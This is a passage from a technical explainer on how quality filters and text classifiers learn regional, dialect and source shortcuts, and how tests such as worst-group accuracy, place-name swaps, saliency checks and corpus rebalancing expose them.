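The best recent evidence on dialect comes from Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*. They tested 16 filters, including those for DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, on web pages in African American Language and in what they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to keep the mainstream pages. African American Language made up about 0.03 percent of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu.

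There are two reasons to be careful with that result. The mainstream pages were about 50 percent longer on average, and many filters favour longer text. The team also used an automatic classifier to find its dialect pages, keeping only those that scored 0.8 or above. When native speakers checked a sample from another web corpus, they found features of the dialect in at most 31 percent of the texts with scores that high. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names, which a filter might reasonably remove.

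For regions, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined four filters meant to remove hateful or sexual text. Two were fixed word lists and two were learned classifiers. The results for sentences mentioning Central America or its people varied enormously:

| Filter | Type | Central American mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | fixed list of sexual terms | 99.3% |
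| Dolma | learned classifier | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | learned classifier | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't mean that a word list removes nearly all text about Central America. The Shutterstock list flags any sentence containing one of its terms, so almost all of these sentences contained one. The two learned classifiers mostly let the same sentences through, so there is little sign that they learned to associate Central America with harm.

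Developers are also extending English quality filters to other languages. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) translated web pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, and trained new classifiers to predict those scores from the original text. They then trained language models on the top 10 percent of pages in each language.

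On a test of cultural knowledge, a model trained with the adapted FineWeb-Edu filter scored 61.6 percent, and one trained with a filter built from multilingual examples scored 61.4 percent. Sabolčec and colleagues conclude that the adaptation adds no regional bias as long as the original English classifier has none, but they didn't test whether that classifier is biased. Their check might also miss a small bias, because both models had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before seeing 63 billion from the filtered data. Choosing pages separately within each language keeps Spanish pages from competing with English ones, but a filter could still prefer pages from Spain to pages from Ecuador.

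Other recent studies measure what a corpus contains, which depends on the web as well as the filters. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, found that American spellings outnumbered British ones in all six corpora they examined, with shares from 73 percent in Wikipedia to 87 percent in a collection of books, perhaps because American spellings are more common in the sources. Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, used web addresses to assign a region to about a quarter of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. Applying the same labels to the pages the filters removed would give removal rates by region, although the labels are rough.

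Regional differences could matter more now because some newer filters are much stricter. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and one region's pages average a fifth of a standard deviation below other pages. A filter that removes the bottom 10 percent of other pages would remove 14 percent of that region's pages. A filter as strict as FineWeb-Edu's, which keeps the top 8 percent of other pages, would keep 5.4 percent of that region's, so the region would lose about a third of its share.

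### Shortcuts in quality filters

Two studies give more direct evidence that quality filters use shortcuts, though neither shortcut is regional. Nait Saada and colleagues trained a filter whose reference corpus, OpenOrca, had shorter texts than ordinary web pages, and the filter learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality. Changing the mix of lengths in the reference corpus didn't solve the problem, but matching the lengths in the ordinary web text did. The filters in *AboutMe* mostly preferred longer pages, so the direction of the preference seems to depend on the texts being compared. A consistent regional difference between the reference corpus and the web text could presumably become a shortcut too.

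Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, aiming to keep the information the same. They then scored both versions with three current filters. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two filters' scores rose by more. Depending on the filter, between 5 and 7 percent of the pages went from a score of 2 or below to passing the usual cutoff of 3. The rewriting may also have made some pages clearer, so part of the increase could be deserved.

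Some of this preference probably comes from the language model that supplied the training scores. On 100 documents chosen mainly because rewriting had changed their scores a lot, human annotators following the same instructions gave scores averaging 0.77 points lower than Llama's. A filter trained to imitate Llama would learn to give similarly high scores.

Barriere and Cifuentes tested classifiers by scoring the same tweets with only the people's names changed. A regional version of this experiment would score the same page twice, changing only the place names or local spellings. The nearest evidence so far comes from Lucy and colleagues, who found English paragraphs that were scored as non-English, apparently because of the names in them. They didn't count how many pages were lost for that reason or replace the names to see whether the scores recovered.

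## Why test scores hide the error, and which tests expose it

Suppose the newsroom sets aside 1,000 labelled stories for testing. They come from the same corpus as the training data, so they have the same mix: 180 conflict stories and 20 others from region A, and 20 conflict stories and 780 others from region B. A classifier that predicts from region alone gets 180 + 780 = 960 of them right, or 96 percent, but mislabels all 40 stories in the two smaller groups.

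The table compares it with a classifier that uses only the word "shelling", which appears in 80 percent of conflict stories and 10 percent of others.

| Accuracy on | Region only | "Shelling" only |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 stories | 96% | 88% |
| Conflict stories from A (180) | 100% | 80% |
| Other stories from A (20) | 0% | 90% |
| Conflict stories from B (20) | 0% | 80% |
| Other stories from B (780) | 100% | 90% |

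A developer choosing between the two on their overall scores would pick the one that ignores what the stories are about. Wang and Culotta give a similar example with the director Steven Spielberg, whose name often appears in positive film reviews. A classifier that treats "spielberg" as praise scores well when the test reviews share that link, but it misjudges reviews that pan one of his films.

### Why more of the same data does not help

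With 1,000 test stories, the margin of error on the 96 percent score is about 1.2 points. With 100,000, it would be about 0.1 points, but the score would still be 96 percent. More training data from the same source would have the same skew, and cross-validation only reshuffles the existing corpus.

A test set can also hide a shortcut if it doesn't contain the cue. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, added invented words to some training texts and let those words determine the label. The resulting models followed the invented words almost every time. On the ordinary test sets, which didn't contain them, average accuracy fell by 0.6 points at most.

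### Empty cells

A classifier's test score can even rise when the stories that would expose its error are missing. If nobody had collected any conflict stories from B, the test set would have 980 stories and the region-only classifier would get 960 of them right, or 98 percent. If the quiet stories from A were missing as well, it would score 100 percent. A classifier that recognised fighting perfectly wherever it happened would also score 100 percent, and nobody could tell the two apart using only the training and test data.

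The film-review experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues had empty cells of this kind, because each planted actor's name appeared in only one type of training review. When the inserted name matched the label, accuracy rose to 97 percent on positive reviews and 87 percent on negative ones. A test set with the same skew would therefore have made the model look much better than it was. The fault showed only when the researchers filled the empty cells by putting the misleading name into each review.

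### Equal scores, different models

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. The paper distinguishes this from cases where the training data actively reward the wrong feature. When "shelling" is the only content cue, the 10,000 stories reward the wrong feature, because a classifier has to use the region to reach 96 percent. But if the content is enough to label every story correctly, a classifier can reach a perfect score with or without the region, and arbitrary details of training may determine whether it uses the region.

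D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Values of β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, but so do β = 0.4 and D = 5. Such pairs fit the early case counts equally well, yet their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

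Language models behave similarly. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the pretrained model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another (natural-language inference). The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test data, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

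McCoy and colleagues then tried sentence pairs in which relying on shared words, a common shortcut, gives the wrong answer. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0 to 66 percent across runs. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the runs that used the shortcut and those that didn't had settled in separate valleys of the loss surface. A little more training is therefore less likely to move a model from one group to the other.

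Choosing the run with the best test score wouldn't have helped much. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five separately pretrained versions of BERT, each fine-tuned 20 times, and found almost no relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the harder pairs (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same ranking of runs on both).

The same paper includes an example in which the population changes. The researchers built 1,000 models that predicted people's eye pressure from their genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of them, just as a conflict classifier can use either "shelling" or the name of a town where shelling is common. All the models did about equally well on British test data. Their results varied much more among people classed as non-British, and a model's rank on the British data was a poor guide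 to its rank on the non-British data (rank correlation 0.135).

Developers therefore have to test the exact model they will deploy, and test it again after retraining, even if only the random seed has changed.

### Accuracy by cell

The most direct check is to calculate accuracy separately in each cell, as in the table above. The lowest figure, called *worst-group accuracy*, is 0 percent for the region-only classifier and 80 percent for the one that uses "shelling", the reverse of their ranking by overall score.

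Large gaps also occur in practice. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT to detect toxic online comments and divided the test comments into 16 cells by whether they were toxic and which of eight demographic groups they mentioned. Accuracy averaged 92.6 percent but was only 59.0 percent in the worst cell.

This check requires a region and a category for every test document, and enough documents for each combination of the two. A classifier that gets 16 of the 20 conflict stories from B right scores 80 percent, but its true accuracy on such stories could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 percent. Only 2.5 percent of the stories from B are about conflict, so finding 200 of them by random sampling would mean labelling about 8,000 stories from B. Searching for likely conflict stories requires less labelling, but it can miss the unusual ones that the classifier also misses.

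Errors in the region labels can hide the problem too. Suppose a program assigns regions to the stories and mistakenly puts 16 of B's 780 quiet stories in A. The cell for quiet stories from A then has 36 stories instead of 20. If the classifier still treats those 16 as stories from B, it labels them correctly, and the measured accuracy in that cell is 44 percent instead of 0.

Wang and Culotta group documents by suspicious words, so they don't need region labels. Their *minority group* contains documents in which such a word should mislead the classifier, such as a negative review that mentions Spielberg. A newsroom could do the same with stories that report no fighting but mention a town known for it. It would still need a list of suspicious words, and no grouping of the test set can reveal anything about a cell with no documents.

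### Averaging over regions

Developers sometimes give each region equal weight so that a large region can't dominate the score. This barely helps in the running example. The region-only classifier is 90 percent accurate in A and 97.5 percent in B, averaging 93.75 percent. The "shelling" classifier is 81 percent accurate in A and 89.75 percent in B, averaging 85.4 percent. The region-only classifier scores higher because each region has one very common category, which it gets right. An average over regions exposes the shortcut only if it also gives the categories equal weight within each region.

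Weighting categories equally reveals more when the categories are places. In *Language Influences on Tweeter Geolocation*, Mourad, Scholer and Sanderson predicted which city Twitter users lived in from the words of their tweets. For users writing in Russian, the model was right 33 percent of the time, while always guessing Moscow, the most common city, was right 34 percent of the time. When they averaged precision (the share of a city's predicted users who really live there) across cities, the Russian model scored 0.6 percent. The Thai model's accuracy was only 10 points higher than the Russian model's, at 43 percent, but its average precision was 26.7 percent, so it had learned far more about where people lived.

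### Word weights and saliency

With a simple classifier, one can look for place names among the words with the largest weights. In the newsroom's logistic regression, the region has a larger weight than "shelling", so the problem would be obvious. In a real corpus, the region's influence may be spread over hundreds of names, none with a large enough weight to stand out.

The size of a weight doesn't show whether a word is a legitimate cue. In Wang and Culotta's classifier of film reviews, the name of the action star Steven Seagal had a larger weight than the word "failure". Someone has to judge which words are legitimate cues, and Wang and Culotta partly automated that judgment. For each word, they looked for similarly worded sentences without it and checked whether the labels differed. A positive phrase about a film "under the direction of spielberg" matched another positive phrase with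 "kevin" in the same place, which suggests that the director's name makes no difference. With 200 to 300 hand-labelled words as examples, the method separated spurious from genuine words moderately well, with scores from 0.66 to 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Neural networks don't have one fixed weight per word, so developers use *saliency methods*, which estimate how much each word in a document contributed to the prediction. These methods can contradict each other. Bastings and colleagues show a film review in which one method ranks "eastwood" as the most important word, two rank it last and a fourth ranks it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

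Bastings and colleagues planted the shortcuts themselves, so they could check which methods found them. The best method for BERT uses the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a word's embedding. Ranking words by the overall size of the gradient put the planted words at the top at least 99 percent of the time in seven of nine tests, while ranking them by its mean succeeded less than half the time. For an older type of network, ranking by overall size found only about half the planted words in most of the tests. They conclude that a method that works on one model, or on a one-word shortcut, may fail on another model or on a two-word shortcut.

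*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested saliency and two other types of explanation on models with planted shortcuts. The explanations were ineffective at detecting shortcuts the user didn't already know about, especially those that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency methods also sometimes indicated a shortcut that the model didn't use. A newsroom that already suspects place names is in a better position, but a highlighted town is still only a reason to run another test.

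### Masking and swapping place names

A developer can test a suspected cue by changing it and leaving the rest of the document alone. If the newsroom swapped A's place names with B's, the region-only classifier would reverse all 1,000 labels, while the "shelling" classifier would keep them all. The test works even for cells that are empty in the corpus, because the swap turns a report of a battle in A into a report of a battle in B. It also doesn't need labelled documents, because changing the town shouldn't change the label, whatever the label is.

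Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues included this test in CheckList, a collection of tests for language software presented in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). They replaced locations in tweets about airlines ("Cuba" became "Canada", for instance) and counted how often the predicted sentiment changed. They did the same with people's names.

| Sentiment classifier | Changed after location swap | Changed after name swap |
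|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7.0% | 2.4% |
| Google | 20.8% | 15.1% |
| Amazon | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| BERT | 7.6% | 6.6% |
| RoBERTa | 6.4% | 2.4% |

These results are for systems from 2019. All five were more sensitive to places than to people, so a study that changes only people's names, like the one by Barriere and Cifuentes, could miss part of the problem.

Large language models have the same weakness when developers prompt them for a label. Munira and Kabir (2026), in *Does Country Matter?*, gave two of them the medical details of people in Bangladesh and asked whether each person had chronic kidney disease. They kept 156 people whom both models had classified correctly, then changed only the country in the prompt. One model, Qwen3 8B, had recognised all 65 people with the disease when the country was Bangladesh, but recognised as few as 50 when it was changed. Nearly all the people without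 the disease were still classified correctly. The changes in the model's answers didn't follow known differences in disease rates or health care between countries, so it doesn't seem to have applied a sensible base rate.

Since all 156 answers were right to begin with, any change could only make the results worse. An irrelevant edit might also have changed some answers, so a good swap test includes a control edit that shouldn't matter. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) does this with reports of violence in West Africa. In a sentence saying that Boko Haram fighters "were repulsed by the military", one edit replaces "military" with "security forces", and the control edit only adds "afterwards". For one of the substituted terms, the edit had an effect in 2 of 12 cases, about 12 percentage points more often than the control edits did. With so few cases, the difference could easily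 be chance.

The apparent size of the change in scores also depends on how it is measured. The 2019 study *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* compares the highest and lowest scores a sentence receives as the names in it change. The average gap was 0.36 to 0.42 for a sentiment model and just over 0.10 for a toxicity model, but this gap tends to grow with the number of names tried. The standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of the scores, was much smaller, at a little over 0.07 for the sentiment model and about 0.02 for the toxicity model.

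Counting changed labels has the opposite problem, because it can miss a real effect. A simple classifier that counts both a town's name and a nationality as evidence gives the cricket report from A a 98.6 percent probability of conflict. Masking the town lowers the probability to 67 percent, but the label is still "conflict". The test would seem to show no effect unless someone checked the probability or masked the nationality too.

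Masking and swapping test only the cues the developer thinks to change. Currencies, local spellings and the name of a news agency may still reveal the region. Masking also gives the classifier unfamiliar text, which can itself cause errors, as it may have done in the native-language experiments on Reddit. Swapping keeps the text more natural but can produce impossible stories, such as a naval battle in a landlocked region. For tasks like hate-speech detection, where a word's meaning depends on the country, a changed prediction isn't always a mistake.

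### A test set from another region

Developers can also collect and label documents from a region that wasn't in the corpus. This takes more work, but the documents are real and contain the new region's cues, including ones nobody thought of.

Overall accuracy can be misleading here too. The newsroom's logistic regression treats any story that isn't from A as if it came from B, so it would give a story from a third region, C, a conflict probability of only 17 percent even if the story contained the word "shelling." If 10 percent of C's stories were about conflict, the classifier would miss all of them and still be 90 percent accurate on C. The developer has to look at each category separately to see the error.

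A poor result on C also doesn't show why the classifier did poorly, as with the protest-news classifiers that did worse on China than on India. Swapping place names in the stories from C would help isolate the effect of the names. A good result on C is evidence only about C, and the classifier might still fail on quiet stories from A.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Most of these tests require a developer to suspect a particular cue. Ravuru and Srivastava's system, UNMASK, uses language models to suggest candidates and then checks whether the classifier really depends on them. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained for natural-language inference. It works like this:

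1. **Propose patterns.** GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, reads small batches of training examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each one as a short computer test that returns true or false for any text. This produced 625 patterns. After the system had repaired faulty tests and removed duplicates, 172 remained.
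2. **Screen them statistically.** The system runs every test on 5,000 labelled examples and looks for patterns that are unusually common with one label. It corrects for the number of patterns tried, and a pattern has to pass again on examples set aside for this purpose. The system then keeps the ten highest-scoring patterns.
3. **Look for signs of use.** A pattern can be common with a label without affecting the classifier. The system therefore takes examples that contain the pattern but have a different label, and checks whether the classifier wrongly predicts the associated label more often than it does when the pattern is absent. For the newsroom, this would mean checking how often quiet stories from A get the label "conflict".
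4. **Edit the pattern out.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The computer test confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. When a person reviewed 100 accepted edits, including some from the toxic-comment data, 94 had kept the correct label.
5. **Measure the change.** The system compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after each edit. It counts a pattern as used if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

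BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Removing the pattern in which the two sentences share more than two words had the largest effect, lowering the predicted probability that the first sentence implies the second by 15 points on average. Three patterns that BERT used had no clear effect on RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same data. So a model doesn't always turn a correlation in its training data into a shortcut.

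The pattern most strongly associated with a label combined a word like "always" in the first sentence with a word like "never" in the second. Neither model counted as using this pattern, which Ravuru and Srivastava take as a sign that the models ignore it. However, they had only 27 edited examples, and the average fall of 7.4 points was almost as large as for some patterns that did count as used, so the models may use this one too.

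On sentiment classification, the system could test five patterns on one dataset and eight on another, and BERT used none of them. Most were sentiment words, such as "superb" and "awful". An edit that removes "superb" but keeps the review positive has to praise the film in some other way, so the result shows only that BERT didn't depend on those particular words, and BERT may still have responded to praise.

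UNMASK has two limits that would matter for regional skew. It can only find patterns that a simple program can test for, which excludes a local writing style or a topic. When a text contains several patterns, the edits usually remove them together, so the measured change can overstate each pattern's effect.

Ravuru and Srivastava didn't target regional cues. In their nearest result, editing out the names of ethnic, religious and racial groups, often along with other patterns, lowered a BERT toxic-comment classifier's probability of "toxic" by about 52 points. A computer test for a list of towns would be just as easy to write, but their system might not propose one. It reads examples in batches of 40, and a town that appears in 0.3 percent of stories, a rate high enough to create a strong shortcut in the film-review experiment, would turn up in only about one batch in nine. A newsroom would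 do better to supply the list of place names itself and use the system's later steps to test whether its classifier relies on them.

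## What appears when the corpus is rebalanced

Suppose the newsroom keeps the same trained classifier but changes the mix of stories. The new corpus has 5,000 stories from each region, and 20 percent of each region's stories are about conflict. Within each cell, the stories read as they did before.

| | Conflict | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Region B | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
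| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

The classifier learned from the old corpus to label every story by its region, so it now flags all 5,000 stories from A as conflict and none from B. The table compares the classifier with the rule that uses only the word "shelling". That rule gives the same results on both corpora.

| | By region, old corpus | By region, new corpus | "Shelling" only, either corpus |
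|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 50% | 88% |
| Precision (share of flagged stories that are about conflict) | 90% | 20% | 67% |
| Recall (share of conflict stories that get a flag) | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Flagged share of all stories | 20% | 50% | 24% |
| True share of conflict | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The classifier makes more mistakes on the rebalanced corpus, but they are the same kind as before. It always misclassified quiet stories from A and conflict stories from B, and the new corpus has 5,000 of these stories, while the old one had 400.

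Nearly all the damage comes from the new shares of conflict within each region. Evening out the regions alone would have left accuracy at 93.75 percent. With equal numbers of stories from each region, the accuracy of a classifier that labels A as conflict and B as quiet is

(1 + a − b) / 2

where a and b are the shares of conflict in A and B. Whenever the two shares are equal, accuracy is 50 percent. If the fighting moved to B and the old shares swapped places, it would be about 6 percent. But if A's stories were all about conflict and B's never were, it would be 100 percent, so a change in the mix can also make a shortcut look better.

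### Why correcting for class shares fails

A developer who sees the flagged share jump from 20 to 50 percent might try to correct the count. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, describe a common way to do this. Let p be the true share of conflict, t the share of conflict stories that the classifier flags, and f the share of other stories that it flags by mistake. Then

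flagged share = t × p + f × (1 − p), so p = (flagged share − f) / (t − f)

The developer estimates t and f from held-out data. In the old corpus, t was 0.9 and f was 200 out of 8,000, or 0.025. The corrected share is (0.50 − 0.025) / (0.90 − 0.025), or 54 percent, which is further from the true 20 percent than the raw 50 percent.

The formula works only if t and f stay the same, which requires conflict stories as a group to read as they did before. They no longer do, because nine in ten used to come from A and now only half do. Both t and f are now 0.5, so the flagged share is the same however much conflict there is, and the formula divides by zero. For the "shelling" rule, t and f are still 0.8 and 0.1, so the correction gives (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), which is exactly 20 percent.

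González and colleagues tested six ways of estimating shares on Amazon reviews. When only the share of positive reviews changed, by about 50 points, simple counting was off by 17 points on average and the best methods by 3 or less. But none of the six was robust to every type of shift they simulated.

Adjusting the classifier's probabilities to the class shares wouldn't help either, because conflict still makes up 20 percent of the stories.

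A correction can work if it treats the regions separately. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, give the example of a company whose customers start leaving more often in some states and less often in others. They assume that, within each combination of state and outcome, customers otherwise look the same as before. If the remaining features distinguish the outcomes well enough, one can work out the new rates without new labels.

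The newsroom could do this with "shelling". The word used to appear in 73 percent of the stories from A and now appears in 24 percent, so by the same formula 20 percent of A's stories are now about conflict. This estimate depends on the assumption. Chen and colleagues point out that if anything at all may have changed, you can't tell from unlabelled data how well a model is doing.

### What an editor would notice

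The newsroom's "conflict" folder would fill with football results, company earnings and storm warnings from A. An editor who opened ten flagged stories at random used to find nine about conflict and would now find two. Of the 4,000 false alarms, 3,600 don't contain the word "shelling".

The missing stories from B are harder to spot, because someone checking the conflict folder sees only the stories the classifier put there. Searching B's stories for "shelling" would help. The word appears in 800 of B's 1,000 conflict stories and 400 of its other stories, so two thirds of the results would be conflict stories the classifier had missed.

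The classifier's confidence is wrong too. In the old corpus, the probabilities from naive Bayes matched the real shares of conflict exactly. In the new one they are far off:

| Story | Classifier's probability of conflict | Actual share about conflict |
|---|---|---|
| From A, "shelling" present | 98.6% | 67% |
| From A, "shelling" absent | 67% | 5% |
| From B, "shelling" present | 17% | 67% |
| From B, "shelling" absent | 0.6% | 5% |

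The average predicted probability rises from 20 to 39 percent, so a chart of average scores would also show a jump.

That jump appears only because A now sends more of the stories. Suppose A had still sent 2,000 stories and B 8,000, but 20 percent of the stories from each were about conflict. The flagged share and the true share would both still be 20 percent of all stories. A chart of totals would look normal, but accuracy would be 68 percent and the classifier would find only 400 of the 2,000 conflict stories. The newsroom should compare the flagged share with a labelled sample in each region, as well as overall.

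Tan and colleagues describe how the same pair of errors could arise in a hospital system that looks for notes about a patient's goals of care. The training notes come from palliative care specialists, who often discuss such goals, and from a random sample of emergency admissions. If the specialists' service starts screening everyone and the other site opens a wing for intensive care planning, the classifier may overcount discussions at the first site and undercount them at the second.

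### Ruling out other explanations

A jump in flagged stories from A could also mean more fighting there. The quickest way to check is to label a random sample. Among 100 stories from A, 20 would be about conflict, give or take 8, while the classifier would flag all 100.

Adding a news source can also produce a jump without any change in events. ACLED (2023), a project that records political violence around the world, warns that adding a productive source creates an "artificial spike" in its data. To avoid this, its researchers first code the source's older reports. If the spike then shrinks or disappears, it didn't reflect a real rise in violence. A newsroom that has added a paper from A could likewise run the classifier on the paper's old issues. The date a source was added isn't enough to show whether a spike is artificial, since ACLED also explains that its researchers sometimes add a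 source because violence is rising.

If the sample shows that the classifier is wrong, the next step is to compare its accuracy in each cell with its accuracy in the same cell of the old test set. New vocabulary or new labelling rules should lower accuracy within cells, whereas in the example the classifier was already getting every quiet story from A wrong before the mix changed. The most important cells in the old test set had only 20 stories each, so the comparison could miss a moderate change.

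*Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring differences in vocabulary by how rare a document's content words are in the training text. It measures differences in sentence structure using sequences of parts of speech, and changes in meaning by comparing a word's embeddings in the training text and the new text. Together, these measures predicted accuracy on new kinds of text better than earlier measures that also didn't depend on the model. When one model moved from telephone conversations to fiction, its accuracy fell from 87.9 to 84.1 percent, and the predicted accuracy was within a percentage point of the actual figure.

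These measures are based only on the texts, so they can miss a change in which category goes with which region. The quiet stories from A use the same words as before, so each would get a normal score. Still, if the stories the classifier gets wrong contain no more unfamiliar words than the rest, new vocabulary probably isn't the cause.

A change in labelling is easier to confuse with a regional shortcut. González and colleagues call a change in what a category means *concept shift*, such as a higher threshold for a positive case. If the newsroom's annotators stopped counting minor clashes as conflict, the share of texts labelled as conflict in A would fall, and the old classifier would seem to flag too many.

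General-purpose diagnostic methods may not separate the two. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use a standard way of splitting a loss of performance into two parts. One part comes from receiving different inputs, and the other from a different relationship between input and label. For the newsroom, the calculation goes like this:

- On the old corpus, the error rate was 4 percent.
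- If each of the four kinds of story in the table above had kept its old chance of being about conflict, the new mix of inputs would have raised the error rate to 15 percent.
- The actual error rate is 50 percent, so the other 35 points come from the changed relationship. For example, stories from A without "shelling" used to be about conflict 67 percent of the time and now are only 5 percent of the time.

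The method would attribute most of the loss to a changed relationship between text and label, but it might give the same result if the annotators had changed their rules. The calculation also needs some kinds of story to occur in both corpora. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) makes this overlap central to its method.

Singh and colleagues go further and test whether some subgroup has lost much more accuracy than the average, and which features could explain the loss. In their example, a model is 85 percent accurate in one hospital and 83 percent in another, a small difference that could hide a large loss for some patients. If the newsroom recorded each story's region, a similar test could point to region as the feature involved, but it wouldn't show whether the events or the labelling rules had changed.

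To check whether the labeling rules have changed, annotators can relabel some of the old stories under the current rules without seeing the old labels. If about 90 percent of those from A are still labeled conflict, the rules haven't changed. Swapping the place names in some of the new stories would then show whether the classifier responds to them.

### Changing only the link between label and confounder

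In practice, many things change at once when a corpus changes, but researchers can isolate one of them by choosing which labelled documents go into the training and test sets. Landeiro and Culotta, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias* (2016), kept the overall share of each label, P(Y), and of each value of the confounding variable, P(Z), the same in both sets. They changed only how often each label occurred for each value of that variable, P(Y|Z), by leaving documents out, without altering any labels.

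The main experiment used the classifier that predicts from tweets whether a user is in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounding variable. The data covered 6,000 users, split evenly among the four combinations of city and gender.

Landeiro and Culotta illustrate the sampling with a case where 30 percent of the men in the training set live in New York, compared with 90 percent in the test set. Half the users in each set are men and half live in New York, so the figures for women are 70 and 10 percent. With these even splits, the correlation between being a man and living in New York is 2b − 1, where b is the share of men who live there, so it rises from −0.4 in training to 0.8 in testing. In the experiments, b ranged from 10 to 90 percent in each set, so in the most extreme tests the correlation changed from 0.8 to −0.8 or from −0.8 to 0.8.

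As the training and test data grew more different, accuracy fell from 85 to 60 percent on one dataset, which the charts suggest was the Twitter one. Always guessing the same city would have been right half the time, so the classifier lost most of its advantage over guessing. The classifier was an ordinary logistic regression based on which words each person used.

Landeiro and Culotta also swapped the two variables, predicting gender with location as the confounder. That setup is closer to the newsroom's problem, but they say only that the results were similar and give no figures.

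The effect was smaller in film reviews, where the label was positive or negative sentiment and the confounding variable was whether the film was horror. Accuracy stayed between roughly 75 and 81 percent. Only about 18 percent of the films were horror, so a misleading link between horror and sentiment could affect fewer reviews. A shortcut tied to a small region would probably also do little harm to overall accuracy, even if it made the results for that region much worse.

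In 2018, Landeiro and Culotta tested a classifier that predicted the sentiment of Yelp reviews. The two confounding variables were whether the business was in Scotland or Wisconsin and whether it sold food or drink. The classifier's F1 score was 0.95 when nothing shifted between training and testing. For the tests with a shift, they report only how it compared with back-door adjustment, a training method that accounts for the confounding variables, which scored up to 15 percent higher. An F1 score can't be above 1, so the ordinary classifier must have dropped to 0.87 or below in at least one test. It isn't clear how much of that drop was due to location.

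### The same test on hospital notes and neural networks

*Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) applied this design to notes from two medical sources. The task was to detect mentions of drug abuse, and the confounding variable was the source of the note. Drug abuse was mentioned in 41.1 percent of the notes from the University of Washington and 19.8 percent of those from MIMIC, an intensive-care database. The researchers think this difference probably reflects how people selected the notes rather than how common drug abuse was at each place.

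They trained a classifier on notes with positive rates of 50 and 20 percent, then varied the rates in the test notes. It scored between 0.87 and 0.95 on a measure that combines precision and recall across all thresholds, with a maximum of 1. The scores dropped when more of the positive notes came from MIMIC, the reverse of the training pattern. When the test notes exaggerated the training pattern, the ordinary classifier did slightly better than one adjusted for the source. Testing a shift in only one direction could therefore make a shortcut seem harmless when it isn't.

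Tan and colleagues ran a similar test on neural networks. They trained the networks on data in which positive cases were about four times as common in one source as in the other, then reversed the ratio in the test data. Both datasets had equal numbers of positive and negative cases, and equal numbers of cases from each source. The table shows accuracy in the worst group after the reversal for networks trained in the standard way.

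| Task | Confounding variable | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | Which of two institutions the note came from | 83% |
| Hate speech | Invented examples or posts from a white supremacist forum | 51% |
| Death in hospital, predicted from early notes | Emergency admission or another route | 37% |

The groups here are presumably the sources, since accuracy within a single cell shouldn't change when only the mix changes. The differences between tasks make sense if networks rely more on the source when the text contains little evidence about the answer. A note about drug abuse usually mentions drugs, but notes from a patient's first two days in hospital may not show whether the patient will survive.

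Stopping the training earlier or later didn't solve the problem, because accuracy on the reversed data never came close to accuracy on data with the original ratio. Scores on the original data also didn't reliably predict which runs would do well after the reversal. The size of the change in the ratio was a much better predictor, explaining between 86 and 97 percent of the variation in worst-group accuracy. Tan and colleagues suggest testing a classifier on a range of artificial mixes before using it, then monitoring the ratio in the incoming data. The newsroom would need some new labels from each region to do that.

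### A change of government in Canada

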